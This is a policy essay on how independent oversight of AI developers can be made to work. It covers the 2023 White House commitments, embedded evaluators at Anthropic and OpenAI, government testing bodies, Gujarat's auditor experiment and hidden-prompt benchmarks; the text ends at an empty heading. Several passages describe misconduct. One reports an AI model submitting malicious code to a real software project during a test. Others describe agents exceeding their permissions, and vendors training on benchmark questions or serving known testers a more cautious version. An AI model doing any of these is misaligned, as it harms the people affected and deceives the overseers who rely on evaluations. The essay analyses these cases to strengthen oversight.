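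In July 2023, seven AI developers agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House, including testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting the models from theft and reporting publicly on safety. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company paid outsiders for finding faults or had a programme for detecting insider threats. They then searched for evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met.

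The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came top with 83.3 per cent, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They averaged 17 per cent on this, and 11 scored zero.

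The scoring measures public disclosure, which can differ greatly from conduct. A company that kept its excellent security secret would score zero for security, while one with weaker security could score full marks by describing it in detail on a web page. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish what they had done. Wang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that some signatories largely don't develop models, so they may have few weights to protect.

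The scores also can't show whether the commitments constrained members, because there is no baseline from before July 2023 and no comparison group. A company that had always tested its models would get the same credit as one that began because of its promise. Forum members were also among the largest and best-funded developers, and may have published more about safety even if they had signed nothing.

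A low score is still a fair criticism of the scheme. The White House created no system for monitoring the promises, and the public couldn't tell from company documents whether most signatories were protecting their models. Wang, Huang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as evidence of completion and require a public report, for example after six months.

More disclosure would help only up to a point. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a safety test or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. An evaluator needs access to internal records to find that out.

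### Why the results differ

Unlike the early version of Responsible Care, ISO 14001 included outside inspection. This can't fully explain their different results, because compulsory certification did not noticeably improve Responsible Care. Results also depend heavily on what inspectors look at and what happens after they find a fault. At INPO, for example, inspection teams watch people at work, and a poor grade has financial consequences.

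Sanctions probably matter most where good conduct costs a company more than it saves. Without outside inspectors or expulsions, Responsible Care reduced accidents but not pollution. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business summary of his research, Andrew King says that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and tend to have impartial checks.

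Misconduct is easier to notice when a scheme has few, visible members, but visibility alone is a weak protection. King and Lenox asked business students which chemical companies they recognised, and found that the better-known firms were more likely to have joined Responsible Care in 1990, perhaps because they had more reason to want the label. Even so, members as a group did not improve faster than non-members.

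A regulator can make a private scheme more effective by punishing the worst offenders, as in nuclear power. The regulator can also achieve much of the result itself, as state hospital inspectors seem to have done. These conditions tend to occur together, and too few schemes have been studied well enough to measure how much each contributes.

The table applies them to the three AI sectors.

| Condition | Education | Health care | Finance |
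|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | None announced for EDSAFE members; a yearly security test under the teachers' union agreement | Certifiers assess how organisations manage AI, not whether products work | Examiners inspect banks, but mostly with their own guides |
| Sanctions | None announced by EDSAFE; the union can revoke a company's status | Loss of a certificate, with no public refusals so far | None under the industry framework; supervisors can order changes |
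| Few, visible members | No, apart from a handful of large suppliers | No; CHAI has counted 3,000 members | Partly; a few very large banks among more than 8,000 institutions |
| Regulator able to step in | Mainly after a data breach or false claim | Yes for medical devices, much less for other software | Yes, through routine supervision |

Finance comes closest to the nuclear industry because supervisors can enter a bank and demand changes. But INPO inspects plants itself and can pass its findings to the regulator, whereas under the Cyber Risk Institute's framework each bank assesses itself. If an examiner uses the government's own guide to find a dangerous chatbot, supervision will have worked, but the framework may have contributed nothing. Banks also compete for customers more than nuclear utilities did, so they have more reason to resist costs that their rivals avoid.

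In health care, the weakest point is that the certificates apply mostly to hospitals, not vendors. A certified hospital can refuse to buy a poor product, but it can inspect the vendor's development process only if its contract allows it. The Food and Drug Administration could provide regulatory backing, but mainly for tools that qualify as medical devices.

EDSAFE meets the fewest of these conditions. The teachers' union agreement meets more of them because it covers a few prominent companies and provides for outside security tests, though its penalties are slow. An INPO-style scheme would be very hard to run across the thousands of products a typical school district uses, but it might be feasible for the few companies whose models many of those products rely on.

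The accident research also suggests which parts of an AI standard members are likely to follow without enforcement. A bank loses money when a criminal tricks its payment agent, so it has good reason to adopt controls against this. It may lose very little when a credit model wrongly refuses a reliable borrower, because most of the harm falls on the borrower. A tutoring company will notice if its chatbot stops working, but may never hear about a pupil who learned something false. If the chemical industry is a good guide, voluntary standards will do more to prevent fraud and outages than to prevent biased decisions and wrong answers.

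Researchers could test that prediction only with better data. The studies of Responsible Care were possible because the law required both members and non-members to report their toxic releases every year, starting before the scheme existed. Schools, hospitals and banks have no comparable public record of failures by the AI products they use. King and Lenox warned in 2000 that a lack of such data would make research like theirs almost impossible in many industries.

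## How independent outside and government evaluators are

Outside evaluators could supply some of the missing evidence about AI failures, and the companies they test don't vote on their standards. But a company can still influence an evaluator by funding its work, limiting what it sees, restricting what it publishes, or hiring from the same small group of people. An evaluator free of one of these pressures may still face the others.

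### Money

Common Sense Media, the non-profit that rates technology for parents, launched its Youth AI Safety Institute on 5 May 2026. The institute sets safety standards for AI that children use, tests products against them and publishes the results, much as crash-test laboratories do for cars. Its budget is $20 million a year, according to *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026). The funders announced at the launch include Anthropic, Pinterest, the Walton Family Foundation, several investors and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI (Common Sense Media, 2026).

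On the institute's website, Common Sense Media acknowledges that some funders make products the institute tests, but says the institute keeps complete editorial independence. Bruce Reed, who leads the institute, told Hendrix that companies have no say in the tests or in what it publishes. Current employees and affiliates of funders can't sit on its board of advisers. The website lists funders without amounts, so parents can't tell how much of the budget comes from AI companies.

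The published ratings show no obvious favouritism. Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk", even though it had been working with OpenAI since 2024. It gave the same rating to Google's Gemini for schools, and rated Anthropic's Claude "moderate risk". But it assessed ChatGPT and Claude before it announced the institute's funding, so these ratings can't show how the institute will treat its funders. A bad rating for a funder's next product would be better evidence of its independence.

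The institute also plans to release open-source tests that developers can run on their own models. Outsiders could then repeat a test and check whether a funder's score was fair. But developers could also train their models on the published questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that bodies outside the leading developers keep some test questions under strict access controls.

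Common Sense Media and OpenAI have also been political allies. They had backed competing California ballot initiatives on children's use of AI, but in January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) announced that both would support a single measure. Common Sense Media wrote the measure, which proposed age checks, a ban on chatbots that make children emotionally dependent, and independent safety audits with results sent to the state's attorney general. These terms would have restricted OpenAI's own products, but an organisation that campaigns with a company still has some reason not to embarrass it. Reed says the institute does no advocacy, but its parent organisation does.

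An earlier dispute concerned undisclosed funding. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. It disclosed OpenAI's funding only the next month, when OpenAI announced a record score. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known of its involvement. Epoch said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that it should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and nobody has shown that it did, but people who read about the score before the disclosure had no reason to ask whether it had.

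Anthropic has been more open about the conflict. In September 2026 it said it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from the inside, but acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. If all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, which the announcement doesn't say, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could afford to lose the contract, although Faculty, the specialist business leading the work, might find it harder.

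Accenture's other dealings with Anthropic are probably a greater conflict. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude, so Accenture could lose sales as well as an evaluation contract if it reported a damaging finding. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One condition is that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they examine, and it is hard to see how Accenture meets it. Some signatories run evaluation organisations that could compete for the same work, but that doesn't make the condition unreasonable.

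### Access

Outside evaluators have mostly tested advanced models before release and through external interfaces, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Such tests may be enough to show whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but they reveal much less about how a developer uses its own AI agents or whether its staff act on warnings.

Suppose a developer's internal agents exceed their permissions once in every 10,000 tasks. An outsider who runs 1,000 similar tasks will see at least one case with a probability of

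1 − 0.9999^1000 = 9.5 per cent

The developer's logs of a million tasks would contain about 100 cases of the problem, so an evaluator who can read them has a far better chance of finding it.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to embed independent evaluators, who would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the access would be permanent, according to Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had started work on these terms. The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). No consortium in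 education, health care or finance is publicly known to have obtained comparable access to a vendor.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of leading developers. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues don't think the two highest levels are feasible yet.

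Anthropic also chose its evaluators, and no law requires it to keep them. It acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see. Kalkar and colleagues find Anthropic's promise of enough access to "meaningfully evaluate risks" vague, and report that developers have given outside evaluators very little time to finish their work. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter want the same access as senior staff who do comparable assessments, including private conversations with employees. A written right of access would help while a contract lasts, but a company that disliked a report could still decline to renew the contract.

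Common Sense Media needs less cooperation from developers because it can test a chatbot by using it much as a teenager would. Developers can't easily stop it from testing a product that is on the market, though it has no access to their internal records.

### Permission to publish

METR will publish its risk assessments of Anthropic, but Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes. Some redaction is sensible, since a report explaining how to defeat a safeguard could help criminals. The AI Evaluator Forum letter allows temporary redactions to protect security, public safety, privacy, customers' information and intellectual property. The intellectual property exception could be broad, because a company might regard most of its safety methods as intellectual property.

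Readers could judge evaluations better if evaluators could always say that they had removed something and whether it affected their conclusion. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed public reports at least quarterly, which would also make a missing report noticeable. Kalkar and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that tensions over publishing findings already threatened the independence of the new arrangements.

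Evaluators also need employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job.

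The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A company with valuable secrets needs rules on who may share them, and employees can break those rules even when they mean well. But if a company applies unclear rules to conversations with evaluators, cautious employees will say less. The AI Evaluator Forum letter calls for protecting evaluators from retaliation and for candid conversations with staff, but its conditions don't include protection for the staff who take part.

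### Shared staff and outlook

Two of the dismissed researchers, Korbak and Balesni, had previously worked for outside evaluators. When they published a paper together in July 2025, Korbak was at the UK's AI Security Institute and Balesni was at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. People also move from AI companies to evaluators. Beth Barnes, for example, worked at OpenAI before founding METR.

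Staff moves between developers and evaluators have benefits. Former developers know where problems are likely to be, and former evaluators may defend outside scrutiny after they join a company. But an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to offend it. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. Few people are qualified, so a strict rule would at first exclude many of them.

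The Youth AI Safety Institute's rule for advisers covers only current ties. Banning current employees doesn't remove old loyalties or friendships. One adviser, John Giannandrea, formerly led AI work at Apple and Google, though this is a mild example because neither company is on the institute's list of funders.

A shared outlook is harder to regulate than a job move. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' employees. The two groups often know each other and think about AI risk in similar ways. The risk is that neither gives much thought to an ordinary harm, such as a tutoring program that marks correct answers wrong. A shared outlook doesn't necessarily make evaluators lenient, since one who worries about engineered pandemics may be stricter about them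 than the company is.

Government oversight can focus narrowly on catastrophes. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that taught a million pupils incorrect arithmetic would not meet that threshold. Sector consortiums are better placed to identify such everyday failures because teachers and doctors can tell them which ones matter.

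### The six companies' promise to hire auditors

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. The December list of participants names SpaceX, which owns xAI, as the sixth company.

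On 3 December the White House published deadlines. Each company agreed to set up its own safety-monitoring team and appoint an outside auditor by 31 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for technical controls must be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" for an independent committee of each board to review compliance by then.

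These promises are easier to check than most of the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, because on 1 January anyone can ask each company to name its auditor. But a company could meet the deadline by hiring a firm with little expertise or by giving a good firm very little access. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no set date for finishing. None of the December deadlines requires them to publish anything.

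The accord is between individual companies and the government, and the Reuters report mentions no role for the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes an industry-supported non-profit that draws on its member firms' expertise, which makes it closer to a sector consortium than to an outside auditor. An auditor that a developer hires is at least a separate organisation, although the developer chooses and pays it.

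### What governments can demand, publish and punish

Government evaluators don't need a developer's money, but some of them need its permission.

| Body | What it can demand | What it can publish | What it can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing by law; developers agree to give access | Its research and results, subject to agreements with developers | Nothing |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nothing by law; developers sign voluntary agreements | Evaluations it chooses to release, subject to confidentiality terms | Nothing |
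| European Commission | Documents, and access to general-purpose models to evaluate them | Its decisions, with confidential information removed | Breaches of the EU's AI Act, through fines and limits on sales |

The UK's AI Security Institute has three years' experience testing advanced models. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it says it isn't seeking to mandate requirements for developers and wants to contribute to an industry-wide effort on standards. That effort could eventually lead to formal standards. For now, a developer that refused to cooperate would lose some credibility but wouldn't break any law.

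The American centre also relies on agreements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it test models before release, and it has completed more than 40 evaluations. Testing without legal powers can still be useful, since developers have fixed faults that government testers found. But a company that expected a very bad result could decline to take part.

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be

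0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

A company that thought it had a 5 per cent chance of receiving that fine would face an expected loss of €30 million, enough to justify a €20 million testing programme on financial grounds alone. Fines may be far lower than the maximum, so the incentive will depend on how the Commission uses its powers.

Public funding doesn't guarantee publication either. Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in August 2026 the White House said it had no plans to release its framework for vetting advanced models. It had reviewed the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so developers knew how the government planned to judge their models, while schools and hospitals did not. There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, but they apply especially to the developers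 whose models will be tested.

The UK institute has shown that a government body can publish an embarrassing result. In October 2026 it released *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about a test three months earlier in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The report was unwelcome for Anthropic and awkward for the institute, which had run the test with internet access and with cyber safeguards turned off. One report doesn't show how often the institute withholds others.

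### Political pressure on government evaluators

A government evaluator can be independent of industry and still have to follow ministers' priorities. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A bank choosing a credit model, or a school choosing software to mark essays, needs evidence about bias. The institute's technical staff may have been as capable as before, but they had less reason to study bias.

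The American body has changed too. The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. By October 2026 the British institute was referring to an American partner called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be the same body under a third name. Frequent changes of mission make it hard to repeat a test over several years to see whether products are improving.

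Politics can also affect which results receive attention. In September 2025 the American centre published an unfavourable evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The centre didn't need DeepSeek's consent, because anyone could download the models. The findings may well have been correct, but they suited a government that wanted customers to choose American AI. An equally prominent report on the failings of a leading American model would be better evidence of the centre's independence.

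The Commission has legal powers, but pressure can still influence it. In November 2025, after complaints from industry, it proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, which include some systems for education and credit. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to protect the body that oversees evaluators from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps. That would reduce one kind of dependence, but the body would still need secure funding and a legal right to information.

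### Advantages over a consortium

The best argument for outside evaluators is that they don't all depend on the same people. Common Sense Media takes developers' money but can test public products without their permission. METR needs Anthropic's permission to work inside the company but says it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. The Commission doesn't need developers' money or consent, though politicians can change its priorities. A company would have to influence all three to hide a serious fault, whereas a consortium's members can agree on a weak test in a single vote.

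Suppose each of three evaluators has a 40 per cent chance of missing or withholding a particular fault. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that nobody reports it is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4 per cent

If all three overlook the same kinds of harm, the chance could be as high as 40 per cent. Hiring several evaluators therefore helps much less if they share training, friends and assumptions. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.

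Outside evaluators can also test a system directly and name it in public, as the Michigan researchers did with Epic's sepsis alert. Most consortium schemes in education, health care and finance instead ask companies for promises or documents. Outside evaluators lose this advantage if they see only selected documents or can't publish what they find. A consortium that published its members' failures on a hard test would deserve more trust than an evaluator restricted in this way.

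The larger problem for schools, hospitals and banks is that most of this testing covers general-purpose models. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, wouldn't show whether a hospital tool built on Claude leaves a patient's allergy out of a discharge summary. The Youth AI Safety Institute is a partial exception because it tests products that children use, and England's planned certification scheme may become another.

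Testing the finished tool requires information from several organisations. The developer knows how it trained the model, the vendor knows what instructions and safeguards it added, and the hospital sees what happens to patients. Kalkar and colleagues note that often nobody collects information about results in daily use. They also describe an unemployment agency in Michigan that relied on an outside company for data from its automated system. The state's auditor, which had no financial tie to the company, asked for that data but could not do its job properly because the agency failed to provide it in a complete, credible and timely form.

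## Design features that reduce capture

The Michigan auditor's independence was of little use without the data. Safeguards against capture often depend on one another in this way. The best evidence comes from pollution control in India, where researchers changed who chose and paid factories' auditors and who checked their work, then measured how the auditors and factories behaved.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

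Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in the plant's air and waste water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant normally chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

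Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when 59 per cent actually did, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues. This happened despite several safeguards. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

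The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system, which had four parts. They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 plants in their sample to the new rules for two years and kept the other 240 under the old ones.

- Assignment: the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Central payment: the auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
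- Back-checks: engineering colleges that did not audit this class of plant repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, in unannounced visits soon after the auditor's own.
- Pay for accuracy: in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Paying for accuracy didn't raise the average fee:

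0.5 × 52,500 + 0.25 × 40,000 + 0.25 × 35,000 = 45,000 rupees

Checking one reading in five was also a stronger deterrent than it may sound. If each false report has an independent 20 per cent chance of a back-check, an auditor who files ten of them will have at least one checked with a probability of

1 − 0.8^10 = 89 per cent

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the limit. The new system lowered that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully for the plants under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the firms' incentives, not from a more honest group of firms.

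An independent survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution at plants under the new system had also fallen, by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, which fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit.

Random selection makes this much stronger evidence of constraint than the studies of Responsible Care or ISO 14001, since plants could not choose which system to join. However, the researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in its own right. They also argue that each change depends on the others. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody back-checked the work. If plants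 chose their own auditors, lenient ones would still win business. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of the work would still skimp on it.

The new system cost more because the fee was nearly twice what plants had been paying and the back-checks were an extra expense. The researchers raised the money themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether plants would have accepted a compulsory levy. Plants could also still cheat in one way, by running their pollution controls harder on the days they knew auditors would visit.

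An AI consortium could copy most of the Gujarat audit design by assigning a laboratory to each tutoring product at random, paying from a common fund and having a second laboratory repeat a fifth of the tests. Mismatches would be harder to interpret than in measurements of sulphur dioxide from a chimney, where two instruments should agree, because two teachers may disagree on whether a chatbot's answer would harm a child. The laboratories would first need a scoring rule clear enough for a mismatch to be a sign of careless work. The consortium would also need some equivalent of the Gujarat regulator, since the plants had little reason to fear an honest report unless someone acted on it.

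### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks that sold packages of mortgages paid agencies to rate those packages. Kalkar and colleagues recount that if one agency refused to give a package the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to packages of risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

Shopping around distorts ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each have a 30 per cent chance of mistakenly giving a bad security the top rating. A bank that can try all three and publish the best result will get that rating with a probability of

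1 − 0.7^3 = 66 per cent

Rating agencies that want repeat business also have a reason to be lenient, and Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest they were. Griffin and Tang found that, within one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. The gap between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies it rated. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

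In 2008 New York's attorney general agreed with the credit rating agencies that clients would pay for ratings upfront. An agency would then keep its fee even if the client disliked the rating, but it might still lose the client's next contract. New AI laws in California and Illinois forbid payment that depends on the result, but an evaluator could still lose future work by reporting a result the client dislikes.

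AI evaluators could limit vendors' shopping for favorable results by publicly registering every test before it begins. A school would then see that a vendor had hired three laboratories and advertised only one result. Vendors could evade the rule with informal trial runs, so the register would have to cover those too.

### Pooled fees and reviews that regulators order

After a series of corporate accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers the auditors of American public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves the board's budget. Public companies and broker-dealers must pay the fees that support it, so a company that dislikes an inspection can't withhold its share.

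However, companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The pooled fees protect the overseer from the companies, and the overseer tries to keep the auditors honest. Former heads of the commission had argued for requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

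Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for advanced AI, modeled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues would go further and put the evaluators' fees into the pool. A fund administrator, independent of companies and evaluators, would collect compulsory fees, assign an evaluator to each company and pay for the work. Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeat tests, which neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto. Of the current proposals, this is closest to the Gujarat system.

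A central fund to pay evaluators would need legislation, and it would concentrate a lot of power in one office. Companies that gained control of its administrator could influence every evaluation at once, whereas a company that pays its own evaluator has to influence that evaluator itself. Publishing the fund's accounts and assigning evaluators at random would make capture harder, partly because random assignment leaves the administrator with fewer favours to give.

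In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority can order a "skilled person" review, in which an outside expert examines a regulated firm at the firm's expense. The authority can appoint the expert or let the firm do so. A supervisor worried about a bank's credit model could use such a review without needing its own specialists. But if the bank appoints the expert, some of the issuer-pays problem returns. Because the authority must first decide that a review is worthwhile, these reviews work better for following up known concerns than for finding hidden ones.

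The Health Effects Institute, which studies the effects of air pollution, shows how an industry can help pay for unwelcome research. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the world's motor vehicle manufacturers fund it jointly. One committee handles the research and another reviews it, and both work independently of the sponsors and of each other. An education consortium could use the same structure to study how often AI tutors mislead pupils. The structure suits shared questions like that better than decisions about whether to certify one company. It also still depends on sponsors who could stop paying.

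A trust can delay an evaluator's need to ask its funder for more money. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' content. Meta can't take that money back, but the board relies on the company for further funding.

### Who votes on the standard

Independent testing adds little if every product already meets the standard. If all five tutoring companies in the earlier example had to agree on a limit, they would settle on 9 per cent harmful answers, so a consortium that wants a stricter limit has to give votes to people who don't sell tutoring products.

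ANSI, which coordinates American standards, expects the committees that develop its accredited standards to balance different interests. For safety standards, this usually means that no single interest group holds more than a third of the seats. Suppose a committee of 12 has four vendors, four school districts, and four teachers, parents or researchers, and needs eight votes to adopt a limit. The eight members who aren't vendors could adopt a limit of 4 per cent without any vendor's support, and the vendors could not pass a weak limit alone. If industry instead held 75 per cent of the seats, the same as its share of CHAI's membership, its nine votes could pass any limit.

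Nobody appears to have tested balance rules in an experiment like the one in Gujarat, so the argument for them is mainly arithmetical and assumes that members vote according to their interests.

Balanced committees are slower and can be unequal in practice. A large vendor can pay an engineer to attend every meeting, while a parent has to take time off work, so the consortium may have to pay parents and similar members for their time. Vendors can also gain votes through how the consortium classifies members. A teaching hospital that develops AI might count as a buyer, and a non-profit that relies on a vendor's donations might count as a public representative. Members should disclose their funding and any products they are developing, and the consortium should classify them accordingly.

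California's law on independent verification organisations (IVOs), according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. The agency must consult "as appropriate" with any of a longer list of groups, including consumer, labour and civil society organisations, but it doesn't have to give them seats, so the companies' place is more secure. Competitors may stop one another from writing a standard around a single company's product, but they have less reason to object to a test that is easy for all of them.

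Membership fees affect who gets to vote. The International Accord, an agreement between clothing brands on factory safety, charges its members on a sliding scale. If an AI consortium charged 0.02 per cent of sales, a vendor with sales of $200 million would pay $40,000 and a startup with sales of $1 million would pay $200. But the consortium would then depend on its largest members, as CHAI may have realised when Microsoft and Amazon left. Capping any one member's share of the budget would reduce that dependence but leave the consortium with less to spend.

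### Hidden questions and the AILuminate benchmark

Keeping some questions secret makes it harder for developers to train their models on a test. MLCommons, the engineering consortium, has built its current safety benchmark around this idea.

MLCommons released its AILuminate benchmark in December 2024 to replace an early version that tested only seven kinds of hazard. AILuminate covers 12, including violent crime, hate and unqualified specialist advice. Developers can practise on about 12,000 prompts, and MLCommons keeps about 12,000 more for official tests. Software judges whether each answer breaks the benchmark's written rules, and MLCommons has published the resulting grades for named models.

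Testing a model on hidden prompts as well as public practice prompts makes cheating easier to detect. If a model broke the rules on 1 per cent of the practice prompts but 6 per cent of the hidden ones, its developer would probably have trained it too closely on the practice set. A consortium that used only public prompts would see only the 1 per cent and might give the model a good grade.

The grades are less precise. AILuminate compares each model with a reference standard based on openly available models. A model graded "Good" breaks the rules 0.5 to 1.5 times as often as the reference. If the reference broke them on 4 per cent of prompts, "Good" would cover rates from 2 to 6 per cent. A school that would accept no more than 3 per cent couldn't choose a product by this grade alone. The top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit of 0.1 per cent.

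Funding is AILuminate's weakest point. Companies pay dues to belong to MLCommons, which has graded models from Google and Microsoft, both founding members. No model earned "Excellent" in the first results, which suggests that members could fall short on the test. However, the only "Poor" grade went to a model from a non-profit research institute. That isn't evidence of favouritism, because researchers had released the model mainly for study. A "Poor" grade for a major member's commercial model would be stronger evidence of the consortium's independence.

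When a tester sends a hidden prompt to a model that runs on the developer's own computers, the developer receives a copy. A contract can forbid the developer to train on it, but the tester would find a breach hard to prove. Replacing the prompts regularly is safer, but it costs money. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the current prompts are sensible, so a consortium should publish prompts once it has retired them.

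AILuminate tests general-purpose chat models, mostly with single questions. An education or health consortium would need its own prompts and longer conversations, but it could copy AILuminate's division between practice tests and official tests.

### Unannounced retests and version limits

A company that knows when a test will happen can prepare for it. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars could recognise an official emissions test and turn up the pollution controls during the test. An AI vendor could do something similar by giving a known tester's account a more cautious version of its chatbot. To prevent this, a tester can open ordinary accounts under names the vendor doesn't recognise. This is easy for a product that anyone can buy, but much harder for a tool that runs only inside a hospital's record system, because the tester would need the hospital's help.

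Evaluators need surprise checks as well. Kalkar and colleagues note that forensic laboratories demonstrate their skill on mock cases, and suggest mixing such cases into evaluators' routine work where feasible. For example, a consortium could send an evaluator a tutoring program with 20 known faults and count how many it found. An evaluator that found only five would be a poor choice for the next assignment, even if it was fully independent.

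AI products also change after a test. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) similarly requires verifiers to have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change, including changes to the training data, the intended use or the setting in which people use the model.

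Repeating the full test after every change would be too expensive for many companies. If a test costs $50,000 and a vendor updates its product every month, it would pay $600,000 a year. A reasonable compromise is a short test with fresh hidden questions after small updates and a full test after large ones. Someone other than the vendor must decide which updates are small, since the vendor would save money each time it chose the shorter test.

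### What follows a failure

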